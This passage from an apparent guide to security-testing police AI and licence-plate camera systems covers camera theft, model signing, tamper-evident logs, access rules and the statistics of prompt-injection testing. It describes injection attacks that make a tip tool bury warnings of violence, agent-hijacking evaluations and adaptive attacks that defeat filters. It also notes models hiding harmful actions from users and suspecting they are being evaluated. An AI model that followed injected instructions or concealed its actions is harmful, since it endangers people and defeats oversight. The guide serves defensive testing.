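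A hacker group called stegan0gram illegally took down a camera from above a roadway and gave its data to journalists. 404 Media and WIRED published a joint analysis in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Why just destroy them*, reports that several sections of the camera's storage were unencrypted, and that one of these held a key to another section containing much of the camera's video and still images. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed locked.

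TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) reports that the clips last one to two seconds each, which adds up to between 8 and 15 hours of video. The figure of 1.6 million images, which some headlines count as stolen, comes from logs of what the camera generated over about 21 days, as 50,200 vehicles passed. The camera may no longer have held all of those images. The hackers did not get into Flock's cloud, where the company keeps most of its data.

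Flock had said in 2025 that a thief would find no footage because images stay on a device only briefly. The recovered clips seem inconsistent with that, as do the more than 27,000 errors the camera logged when it tried to save full-resolution images to storage that was already full. A camera that keeps running out of space is probably not deleting files as fast as its designers intended. Ashmere should therefore test a camera after several weeks of use in difficult conditions, including a poor mobile signal, and record the date of the oldest image on it.

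The company replied that removing its cameras is illegal, that nobody had used its process for reporting flaws, and that it had too little detail to assess the claims. Six days after the analysis appeared, Castaldo (2026) announced in *Flock Security Testing 2026* that older plate readers now had Secure Boot, which makes each stage of the start-up software check the signature of the next. Castaldo presented this as the fix for the flaw that had let thieves reach stored images.

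Secure Boot stops a thief from starting the camera with altered software. By itself, it doesn't encrypt anything, and a thief can copy the storage directly without starting the camera. A retest should repeat the copying and look for the key again. If the retest only checks whether altered software will run, the camera could pass with the key still in readable storage.

### Why a test of the API misses the camera

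An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that other software may send to a service. Security testers like APIs because they can test them remotely. To test a license plate reader's API, they might send pictures to the server, try to get in without a login, and count how many queries it allows before blocking them.

Software on Flock's cameras detects people, vehicles, bicycles and plate-like shapes, crops the pictures and uploads them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers find encryption keys stored on stolen Flock camera despite company's denials*. The servers appear to read the plates. When WIRED ran the recovered detection models on test footage, the models easily detected a person in a selfie, Digital Trends reports.

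A team that tested only the API could find no flaw in the query limits and still miss the models stored on the camera. Someone who steals the camera gets the original model files without sending a query. The thief can then search offline for stickers and patterns that confuse the detector. The detector already had trouble with some patterns, and once mistook an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag for a license plate.

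The damage was limited here because the model that reads the plates seems to have stayed on the servers. Another vendor might put that model in the camera to save on mobile data. Before agreeing the scope, Ashmere should ask for a list of every model and where each copy runs, including any on officers' phones.

Flock's own 2026 test was much broader than an API test. Between January and March, the security firm Bishop Fox examined cameras, apps, the cloud and all the source code, with full inside knowledge, and found 36 issues, two of them critical. Castaldo states that Flock has fixed all the critical and high-severity issues and that Bishop Fox has confirmed the fixes. Three medium-severity issues remain open. Flock has partly fixed two and is completing the repairs. The third is an old version of Android on first-generation cameras. Flock writes its own security patches for it instead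 of replacing the hardware.

The severity groups in the public summary account for only 28 of the 36 issues, and the fixed issues add up to 25, although the headline figure is 24. The differences may have a simple explanation, such as eight minor notes and one repair awaiting confirmation. The published scope also doesn't mention data poisoning, model extraction or prompt injection. Customers can download the full report, so a police force with Flock cameras has no reason to rely on the summary.

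### Signatures on data and models

Whoever holds the private key can sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the file has changed. A camera can sign each sighting, and a vendor can sign each model.

The signature is useless unless something checks it at the right moment. Ashmere's team tries to load four model files on the twin, with these invented results:

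| Model file | Correct response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few numbers changed | Refuse | Refused |
| Signed with a stranger's key | Refuse | Refused |
| Genuine, but two years old | Refuse | Loaded |
| Genuine when installed, then altered on the server | Refuse at the next start | Loaded |

The two-year-old model loaded because its signature is still valid. An attacker could use an old model to bring back a weakness the vendor has since fixed, so the system should also check the version. Administrators will sometimes need to restore an older model after a bad update, and the system should require a second person's approval for this.

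The fourth result means the system checks signatures when it downloads a model but not when it loads one. Anyone who gets into the server can swap the file between those two steps. The team should run the same test on data by changing one character of a plate in a stored sighting and checking whether a search still returns the sighting without a warning.

Start-up checks such as Flock's may not cover the models either. Castaldo describes these checks as verifying the system partitions, the parts of storage that hold the operating software. If a vendor stores its models elsewhere to make them easier to update, an intruder could replace one without breaking the chain of signatures.

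*Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) states that the company retrains its plate-reading models every week, which could mean about 52 new files a year. Nobody is likely to review each one carefully and sign it by hand. If a program signs whatever comes out of the training system, anyone who can put a file into that system can get a genuine signature for it. A team should ask who can start the signing program, and should submit a harmless, unapproved file on the twin to see whether the program signs it.

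### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed this exact file. It doesn't show that the contents are true or safe.

If a vendor trains a model on the dishonest labeller's bumper-sticker pictures and signs it, the signature will still pass verification on every camera. The signature will also protect the poisoned model from changes, including attempts to repair it.

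Signed recordings have the same limitation. If a suspect near a body camera speaks an instruction meant for the drafting software, the camera signs an authentic recording that contains the injection. A plate reader will likewise sign an accurate image of a false plate.

Vendors sometimes answer questions about poisoning by describing their signatures. Signatures help trace which cameras received a bad model after someone finds it, but they don't help anyone find it. Ashmere's team can demonstrate this limit to a doubtful buyer by signing the poisoned test model with the twin's own key and loading it. The model should load, and that is not a finding against the signature system.

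### Logs that reveal alteration

An administrator can usually edit an ordinary log like any other file. A hash-chained log makes such edits harder to hide because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a piece of text, and any change to the text produces a different hash.

Suppose a sergeant at Ashmere, user 17, puts an ex-partner's car on the hot list, looks at where it has been and then takes it off. The real hashes would be 64 characters long, so these are shortened inventions:

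| Entry | What happened | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, user 17 adds a plate | None | A7F2 |
| 2 | 09:40, user 17 views the plate's sightings | A7F2 | 3C90 |
| 3 | 10:15, user 17 removes the plate | 3C90 | E15B |

To hide the search, someone changes "user 17" in the second entry to "user 23". The entry's hash is now 9D44, but the third entry still contains 3C90. A program that recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

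A more careful culprit also replaces 3C90 with 9D44 in the third entry, which changes that entry's hash from E15B to 61F8. Every link now matches. Computing a hash requires no secret, so someone who controls the whole chain can rewrite it from any point onwards, and a checking program that has only the rewritten log will detect no error. Deleting the last entry is even easier because no later entry contains its hash.

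Outside anchoring closes most of this gap. Every hour, the system sends its newest hash to someone Ashmere's administrators don't control, such as the city auditor. The auditor received E15B at 11:00. When the log later shows 61F8 in its place, the auditor knows that someone has changed the history. The auditor doesn't need to see any plate numbers to detect this.

The auditor can't tell from a hash what the original entry contained, so the force also needs a copy of the log that the same administrators can't alter. Entries made since the last anchor can still be rewritten, for up to an hour in this case. No chain protects against an entry that was false from the start, perhaps because user 17 had borrowed a colleague's login.

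The team should change one log entry on the twin, delete one from the middle, delete the newest and finally rewrite the whole chain. It should then ask the person who normally checks the logs to find the changes. At some forces nobody has that job, which the test will quickly show. Castaldo doesn't mention log alteration in the summary of Flock's 2026 test, so a customer would have to look in the full report or ask.

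### Whether logs can explain an AI error

Even a log that nobody can alter contains only what its designers chose to record. Suppose a suspect says "I've got to run", but the signed police report quotes him as saying "I've got a gun". The transcription software may have transcribed his words incorrectly, or the language model may have changed them. The officer may also have introduced the mistake, in notes given to the software beforehand or in edits afterwards.

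EFF found in 2025 that the logs for Axon's Draft One recorded whether an officer had requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings. An investigator looking into an error in a report might learn that the officer requested a draft at 18:02 and signed at 18:09. The transcript would show whether the transcription software caused the error, but if it didn't, the investigator couldn't tell the model's words from the officer's. Running the software again wouldn't help because the second draft might differ from the first.

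Axon had promoted this audit log as its main transparency measure, according to EFF. The log records who used the software and when, but some departments couldn't list the reports the software had helped to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 by searching for the disclosure it required in each one.

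Axon deliberately chose not to keep the drafts. An Axon product manager explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon manager compared the AI draft to the earlier versions that officers don't save when they type a report themselves. The comparison is weak because when an officer types alone, there is no doubt that the officer wrote each sentence.

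Under California's Penal Code section 13663, in force since January 2026, a police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also record who used the AI and which footage went into it. EFF pointed out that either Axon would have to change its product or officers would have to save the drafts themselves.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (May 2026) includes an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", so the old complaint that nobody can keep the original draft seems out of date as a general statement. A force still has to check its own settings. The guide also states that for officers who work in Axon Evidence, the company's evidence-storage system, the draft they are editing exists only in a browser tab and disappears when they close it.

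Officers can now dictate or type extra details before the software writes the draft. The audit trail shows that they added details, but the system doesn't store the details themselves. If an officer typed "gun", the word would appear in the saved first draft, and an investigator would wrongly blame the model. California's law doesn't clearly cover these notes, since it requires the audit trail to identify only the user and the footage. Officers can also copy up to half of a draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the software asks for their signature.

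Ashmere can test how well its records help an investigator trace mistakes. The team acts out 20 incidents and plants one mistake in each, five at each of the four stages. After three months, it gives an investigator the surviving records and asks where each mistake came from. The investigator can identify the five transcription errors from the recording, transcript and final report. Adding the first draft also reveals the officers' five later edits. The investigator needs the officers' notes as well to explain all 20 mistakes.

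The vendor can compare versions of a report. Axon (2025) described a workflow that compares the generated report with the submitted one and stores the result.

In November 2026 a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, gave limited weight to an arrest narrative written with Draft One because there was so little information about the AI's contribution. The commissioner rejected the felony charge in that case for a separate reason, a lack of evidence that the alleged victim feared immediate injury. In a drunk-driving case that month, the commissioner released the suspect because the court couldn't tell how much of the trooper's statement a different AI product had written, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*.

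### Whether the access rules hold

Access rules determine who may see, search or change what. In late 2025, at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras, which can zoom in on people and follow them, were open to anyone on the internet without a password. A reporter stood at a junction in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself live on his phone. Viewers could also download 30 days of video and change settings, according to 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*.

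Castaldo explained that a mobile carrier had moved a small number of cameras from a private network to the public one. The page for technicians had no login because only people on the private network were supposed to reach it. Flock has since added a username and password, and an alarm for such network changes.

Flock and the press disagree about what a visitor could do. WPTV, a Florida television station, reported that outsiders could delete video, while Castaldo wrote that nobody could control the cameras or delete or modify recordings. A tester could settle this in an afternoon by trying every control on a spare camera. Castaldo also argued that viewers saw only what they could have seen by standing under the camera, but a person standing there can't watch the past month's footage or follow a rollerblader from one camera to the next.

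Testers should remove one barrier at a time and see whether the next one holds. At Ashmere, the team connects a spare camera with no real footage on it to an ordinary network and tries to open the camera's pages.

Attackers more commonly get in with stolen passwords. In November 2025 Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Flock. They wrote that malware had stolen the passwords of at least 35 customer accounts (Senator Wyden's office, 2025). Flock offered but didn't require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity, such as a code.

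Flock said it had turned on multi-factor authentication by default for new customers since November 2024 and that 97% of its police customers used it, according to TechNadu's *Stolen Police Logins Raise Flock Safety Surveillance Camera Security Concerns*. Flock has more than 5,000 police departments as customers, so the remaining 3% would be about 150. Even a few unprotected departments could pose a wide risk, because about three-quarters of police customers had joined a nationwide search tool that let a single account search cameras across the country. Nobody has published how many of the 35 stolen passwords would have worked without a second authentication factor.

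In August 2026 Flock made multi-factor authentication mandatory. A team should still try to get in with only a correct password through every access point, including the phone app, the API and the password-reset page, because the requirement may not cover them all. It should also ask which authentication methods the vendor accepts. The letter criticised codes sent by text message, which attackers can intercept or trick people into revealing.

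Requiring a second proof of identity is less effective against colleagues who share accounts willingly. The letter describes a federal drug agent who ran searches through the account of a detective in Palos Heights, Illinois. The detective confirmed that members of their task force commonly did this. A mandatory code would have made sharing more awkward, but a willing detective can read it out over the phone.

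Next the team tests what each account can do. Ashmere has five kinds of account (officer, sergeant, analyst, neighbouring department and vendor support) and lists 12 actions, such as adding a plate or exporting a face search. Of the 60 combinations, the written policy allows 22 and forbids 38. The team tries all 60. It then repeats the test after a sergeant changes jobs, an analyst leaves and a neighbouring department loses its access, because accounts often keep permissions after the reason for them has ended.

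To test sharing between departments, Ashmere needs a test account in the neighbouring department and a search that should fail, because a settings page shows only how sharing is meant to work. Flock Safety (2026) wrote to Californian agencies about renewed attention to their past sharing settings and described upgrades it had made between March and June 2025.

Some access rules depend on the honesty of the person they restrict. Flock now lets a city share its cameras for some offences and block searches for others, such as immigration enforcement. Langley adds that every police search will need a case code by the end of 2026, except in emergencies, which the software will flag for review. But TechSpot notes that officers have typed nonsense as the reason for a search. A plausible false reason is harder to catch. The team should search for an invented plate under "stolen vehicle" with a made-up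 case code. If the search goes through, the software is checking only that the field is filled in, not that the case exists.

Flock's remaining safeguard looks for unusual behaviour and will lock an account until an administrator reviews it. Langley links earlier reviews of this kind to the arrests of several officers. That is better evidence than most security features have, but it doesn't show how many officers the software missed. Ashmere's team should use one test account to make 500 searches in a day, and another to look up the same invented plate once every weekday for six weeks, each time with a plausible case code. A stalker would behave more like the second account, so the force should know how many weeks pass before the software locks it.

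## How many trials are needed and what the results show

If Ashmere's hot list rejects a command from an officer's account today, it will almost certainly reject it tomorrow. A language model is less predictable, and may ignore the instructions in a hostile tip nine times and follow them the tenth. One confirmed success proves the weakness exists, however many other attempts failed. If every attempt fails, the team can only estimate an upper limit on how often the attack works, and that limit depends on how many attempts it made and how much they differed.

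### What a clean run can show

Suppose an attack works with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team looks for the value of p at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After 300 attempts with no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. If the attack worked more than 1% of the time, fewer than one in 20 such tests would produce no successes.

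Thirty attempts without a success only lower the upper bound on an attack's success rate to about 10%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. Ashmere planted 20 canaries among its camera images and none reached the training set, but the true rate at which canaries reach it could still be as high as 14%.

A few successful attacks quickly raise the upper bound on the true rate. Ashmere's pass mark for the tip form allowed three successful attacks in 300, a measured rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6%. If the force wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, it has to allow no successes in 300 attempts, or run about 775 and allow up to three.

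### Repeated attempts

Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Spread over a year, 200 hostile tips would be about four a week among Ashmere's usual 400. A suspect talking to an officer on a doorstep gets one attempt, perhaps two. The team should therefore estimate how many attempts each attacker could make before somebody noticed, and report the chance of at least one success over that many attempts as well as the rate for a single attempt.

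Published attack success rates for Anthropic's models also rise with repeated attempts, though more slowly than the formula predicts. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and a chart Schneier reproduces in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
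|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

Only the last two rows come from the same test, so the table doesn't rank the models. The gap is probably there because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy tasks succeed within the first few attempts, and further attempts on the hard ones add few successes. The formula is therefore a cautious estimate for an attacker who keeps repeating similar attempts, but it can underestimate the risk if the attacker learns from each failure.

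### When attempts resemble one another

The rule of three is also unreliable when attempts are similar, and here the error makes the system look safer than it is. Suppose Ashmere's 300 attempts are ten ideas, each reworded 30 times. If all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the team has effectively made only ten attempts, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

Rewordings of the same idea usually give results that are partly correlated. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of attempts as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of attempts and m is the number of rewordings per idea. The correlation ρ is 0 if results for rewordings of the same idea are no more alike than results for different ideas, and 1 if they are always the same. With 30 rewordings per idea and a ρ of 0.2, the 300 attempts count as about 44 independent attempts, and the bound rises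 to about 7%. The team can't estimate ρ from a run with no successful attacks, so it has to take a value from an earlier round or give the bound for several values. It can usually lower the bound with less work by writing more ideas and fewer rewordings of each.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large test of this kind, in which the developer ran 11 models through 949 attacked tasks on one benchmark and 560 on another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted every attack, which by the rule of three would put its true failure rates below about 0.3% and 0.5%. But every attack used the same message template, written to look as if it came from the user, so these bounds apply only to that template in those tasks. Reflection AI warns that a score of zero doesn't mean a zero failure rate against other attacks.

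The company's own model, Beam, followed the fixed message in 3.1% and 3.6% of tasks. A short standing instruction to ignore orders found in retrieved material cut these rates to 0.3% and zero. In another test, Gray Swan's attack software made up to 200 attempts on each scenario. Few attempts worked, but the software found at least one working attack in most scenarios, so a persistent attacker can succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. That test ran in a different environment, probably without the standing instruction, so it doesn't show that the instruction fails.

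### The US agent-hijacking evaluation

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is the clearest official demonstration of both problems. CAISI tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to injection, in AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task, such as sorting email, and came across data containing an instruction to do something harmful. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out that instruction.

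CAISI first fixed bugs in the scenarios and added harmful tasks, including running a malicious program and copying all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. Then its staff and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the tasks in one workplace and tested them on the rest. The strongest existing attack had worked 11% of the time, and the strongest new one worked 81%. The new attacks also worked in the three other workplaces, where nobody had tuned them.

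The 81% is convincing because it comes from held-back tasks, which the attackers couldn't tailor their wording to. Ashmere's team can do the same by developing its hostile texts on half of its invented case files and reporting results only from the other half.

Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every task had been equally easy, 25 attempts would have brought the rate close to 100%, so at least one task must have been much harder than the average suggests. The single-attempt results support this, since the agent often ran the malicious script but seldom completed a long sequence of stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom.

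### Newer models

Models have improved a lot since then, but no published competition has found one that nobody could break. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants still broke Opus 4.5 on 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours in the main rounds.

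Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Few real attackers would have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit for attacks that get one turn. When they reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. A police team that can't reproduce a success may still have found a real weakness, so it should run the text many more times before dismissing the result.

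The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. The contest recorded 8,648 successes, which is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those that contestants submitted for judging. The published margins of error are very narrow and probably understate the uncertainty, because they appear to treat every attempt as independent even though contestants reused methods that worked.

By July 2026, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. The success rate was 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company in Schneier's chart.

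As the rates have fallen, models' suspicion that they are being tested has become a bigger problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Ashmere's invented tips should therefore contain the spelling mistakes, grudges and irrelevant detail found in real ones.

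### Attackers who study the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using software that proposes an attack, scores the result and tries a revised version. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people. Their attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

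One of the 12 was Spotlighting, Microsoft's method of marking text, which had cut the success rate of older attacks to under 2%. In the new study, a standard set of attacks beat it about 1% of the time, and the adapted attacks beat it more than 95% of the time. Three of the four filters tested let through over 90% of adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. On a selected group of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human contestants collectively succeeded in every case.

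These rates would probably overstate the danger to Ashmere's tip form, because the software attacking the filters could see each filter's confidence score, while a tipster sees only a receipt number. But a determined attacker could practise on another model first. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but seldom the other way round, so attacks that once fooled a weak model are a poor test of a strong one.

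A fixed test suite is useful for checking that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability, but it can't show how the system would fare against someone who has read about its filter. Ashmere should spend part of its budget on testers who know the defences and have time to work on them. The rule of three doesn't apply to their attempts, because they choose each one in light of the last. A clean result is better measured by effort, such as two testers working for ten days without finding a way in. Nasr and colleagues point out that even the best evaluation can't prove that a defence is secure.

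### Results by route and goal

Suppose Ashmere tests three routes into its tip tool and gets these invented results:

| Route | Tip ranked too low | False claim in the summary | Both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | 1 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |
| Phone tip typed by a call-taker | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 1 of 80 (1.3%) |
| Tip forwarded by a neighbouring department | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
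| All routes | 11 of 150 (7.3%) | 3 of 150 (2.0%) | 14 of 300 (4.7%) |

The overall rate of 4.7% doesn't show that one route worked every time. Perhaps the tool treats partner agencies as trusted sources and skips the filter for their tips. If the team had sent another 300 hostile tips through the web form, the overall rate would have fallen to about 3%, even with nothing fixed.

Ten attempts are enough to establish this weakness. If an attack works all ten times, its true success rate is at least 74% at 95% confidence, provided the attempts differ. The zero beside it is much weaker evidence, since an attack that fails all ten times could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. A team that tests dozens of combinations will also find a few that look bad by chance, so it should repeat the worst ones with fresh texts before deciding what to fix first. But it shouldn't wait for the repeat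 before closing a route where the attack worked all ten times.

### Errors in scoring

A success rate also depends on what counts as a success. Dziemian and colleagues usually required the agent both to take the harmful action and to hide it from the user. Opus 4.5 hid fewer than a quarter of its harmful actions, so the 0.5% success rate against it would have been about 2% if the action alone had counted. An unauthorised plate search matters whether or not the agent hides it.

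A low attack success rate may only mean that the model does very little. In Reflection AI's tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra followed the planted message in 1.2% of tasks on one benchmark, a lower rate than several stronger models. But even without an attack, it finished only 61% of ordinary tasks on that benchmark and 22% on the other.

AI graders add their own errors. Lempinen and colleagues cite earlier work that found simple rule-based graders too crude and AI graders hard to control, and that recommended using AI and people together. A hostile text can also fool the grader, so Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand. In the contest, the AI judge never saw the attacker's text, which removed the most obvious way to influence it, and a separate program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

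To check a grader, people should read a random sample of the outputs it flagged and another of the outputs it passed, without seeing its verdicts. The second sample is needed to find successes the grader missed. Suppose the grader flags 150 of 1,000 outputs. People read 100 of the flagged outputs and find 55 real successes, then read 200 of the other 850 and find two. The estimated total is 150 × 0.55 + 850 × 0.01, or about 91, so the estimated success rate is 9%, compared with 15% if every flagged output is counted as a success. The estimate for the passed outputs is imprecise because it is based on only two successes. The grader missed at least two and perhaps as many as 30.

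The human readers' scoring also needs checking. If successes are rare, two readers can agree on 95% of outputs while disagreeing on most of those that either one calls a success. If each calls 5% of outputs successes, they would agree about 90% of the time by chance. The team should review the outputs the readers disagree on, tighten the definition of success, and rescore every output with it.

### From rates to severity

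An attack's success rate can set priorities only when combined with the attack's consequences for people. Reach, meaning how many systems the same attack can affect, comes first because it multiplies the other harms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the example of a single hostile email that is sent to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarises it. Similarly, a text that fools Ashmere's tip tool may fool the same tool in every department that bought it.

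An attack is reversible only if its consequences can be undone, and restoring the data may not undo them. Ashmere can delete a false hot-list entry in seconds, but it can't undo an armed stop that has already happened. Detection helps only if it comes before the harm. If the tool buries a warning on Friday, an alert on Monday may come too late for the victim. OWASP advises testers to consider both whether an attack raises an alert and how quickly someone responds.

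For irreversible harm, the force should use the upper bound on the attack success rate instead of the measured rate. Suppose people send 40 hostile tips a year to discredit warnings about violence, the tool resisted all 300 test attacks, and analysts miss 60% of the summaries that go wrong. The upper bound is then about 1%, which allows up to 40 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.24 missed warnings a year, or about one every four years. Lowering that to one every 40 years would take about 2,900 independent attempts without a success.

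At some point, a force gains more from fixing its workflow than from running extra trials, which only reduce its uncertainty about the model. For example, people would be safer if a second analyst read the original of every tip that mentions violence and the miss rate fell from 60% to 6%.

### CVSS and the AI scoring schemes

Most of the security industry rates flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The base score in version 3.1 combines how easily an attacker can use a flaw with how much the flaw harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected software. A hostile tip needs no login or special skill, but it changes only one record, so a scorer could reasonably rate its harm to integrity as "low" and its other harms as "none". A malformed tip that crashes the form does "high" harm to availability.

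| | Hostile tip buries a warning | Malformed tip crashes the form |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 base score | 5.3 (medium) | 7.5 (high) |
| Reach | One potential victim per tip | Every tipster until the restart |
| Reversibility | None once someone has been attacked | Staff restart the form, and most people try again or phone |
| Chance of detection | Low, because the summary reads normally | Nearly certain, within minutes |
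| Harm to a person | Serious injury or death | Usually a delay |

A police force should fix the flaw in the first column before the one in the second. A different scorer might rate the harm to integrity as "high", which would raise the first score to 7.5, equal to the second. CVSS version 4.0, from 2023, lets an organisation raise its own score when a flaw endangers human safety, but the base score that a vendor publishes doesn't include this adjustment. Neither version has a field for recording that an attack works 5% of the time.

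Newer schemes try to cover what is specific to AI. OWASP recommends ranking findings about agents by how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect lasts between sessions, whether it spreads to other agents and whether anyone can undo it. These factors suit a case assistant with search tools quite well. They would account for a false tip that stays in Ashmere's database and influences later summaries.

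A separate OWASP project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, scores severity numerically. An early version from 2025 averaged the CVSS score with a rating for how independently the system acts, then adjusted the result for the threat. Ashmere's tip tool takes no action itself, so it might rate 3.5 out of 10 for independence, which would reduce the buried warning's CVSS score of 5.3 to an average of 4.4. Later versions may weigh this differently, but any scheme built around autonomy has a weakness, because a police tool can do serious harm by writing one misleading sentence for an officer who acts on it.

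Ashmere should still record the CVSS score, because vendors use it to set repair deadlines. Ashmere should put its own rating next to the CVSS score and give the highest priority to any reproducible attack that could get someone killed before anyone notices, even if the attack's measured success rate is 1%.

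## Writing the report, disclosing it and retesting

Once Ashmere has decided which faults matter most, its team has to describe them to people who weren't at the test. A vendor's engineer needs to reproduce the attack, a prosecutor needs to know which cases it could have affected, and whoever manages IT next year needs to know whether the result still applies.

### What the report should contain

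The team should identify the tested version precisely enough that someone can later check whether the system has changed. If the model runs on Ashmere's own servers, a hash of the model file is enough. If it runs on the vendor's servers, the team needs the vendor's version number and copies of the standing instructions, filter settings and tool permissions. OWASP also asks for the steps to reproduce each attack and its success rate.

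European buyers should find some of this material in the vendor's files. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4*, the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, including test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. This documentation is mainly for regulators, so a police force should ask for a copy in the contract.

Suppose the team follows up its most worrying result, in which hostile tips from a neighbouring department fooled the tip tool all ten times. The table compares a complete finding, with invented figures, to a vague one.

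| Part | Complete finding | Vague version | What is wrong with the vague version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | An instruction hidden in a forwarded tip makes the tool rank a warning of violence too low. The tool skips its filter when a tip carries a partner department's signature. | "The tip tool may be open to prompt injection." | It gives no route, harm or cause. |
| Version | Tip tool 4.2 on the test twin, with the model, instructions and filter settings in service on 9 November 2026 | "The current version" | Nobody will know in a year which version that was. |
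| Attacker | A member of the public with no login, who sends a tip to a neighbouring department | "A malicious actor" | This could be a teenager or a foreign state. |
| Scope | Web, phone and forwarded tips. The team did not test email attachments, because the twin could not open them. | "A comprehensive assessment" | Readers will assume that attachments passed. |
| Method | 40 new hostile texts, each based on a different idea, and the same 40 tips without the instruction. One run each. | "Extensive testing" | It could mean four attempts or 4,000. |
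| Result | The tool ranked 37 of 40 hostile tips too low (at least 82%, at 95% confidence) and 1 of 40 clean tips. Analysts missed 22 of the 37. | "A high success rate" | There are no counts and no comparison with clean tips. |
| Affected decision | Whether an analyst reads a warning of violence the same day. The tool has handled about 480 forwarded tips since the fault appeared on 3 August. | "Possible operational impact" | Nobody can tell whether to look at old tips. |
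| Fix | On 23 November the vendor applied the filter to forwarded tips. Analysts read every forwarded tip in full until the chief accepts the retest. | "The vendor has addressed the issue." | It doesn't describe the change. |
| Remaining risk | After the fix, 2 of 40 new texts worked. The true rate could be as high as 15%. | "Residual risk is low." | "Low" has no number behind it. |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or the next change to the model, filter or sources of tips | None | A salesperson could still quote it in 2029. |

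Everything in the vague version is true, so a manager has little reason to object to it. The complete version leaves out the hostile texts, which belong in a restricted annex.

The team should report cryptographic and logical resilience as separate findings, even when they concern the same message. Here the tool passed the cryptographic test by refusing all 20 forwarded tips that the team had altered after the neighbouring department signed them. It failed the logical test because it treated the contents of any tip with a genuine signature as trustworthy. A single verdict of "partly secure" might lead the vendor to replace keys that already work.

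### Who receives what

| Recipient | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Police chief and system owners | The full report and annex | As soon as the team confirms a serious finding, then at the end |
| Vendor | Findings about its product, and enough hostile texts to reproduce them | The same day |
| Other forces that use the product | The affected versions and a temporary safeguard | Within days |
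| Oversight body, such as the city auditor | The full report, with the annex to read on police premises | At the end |
| Prosecutors | The fault, its dates and error rates, and the cases it may have touched | As soon as it could affect a case |
| Defence lawyers | Whatever the law requires prosecutors to disclose, under a protective order if necessary | Early enough to use it |
| Public | A summary | On a date fixed in advance |

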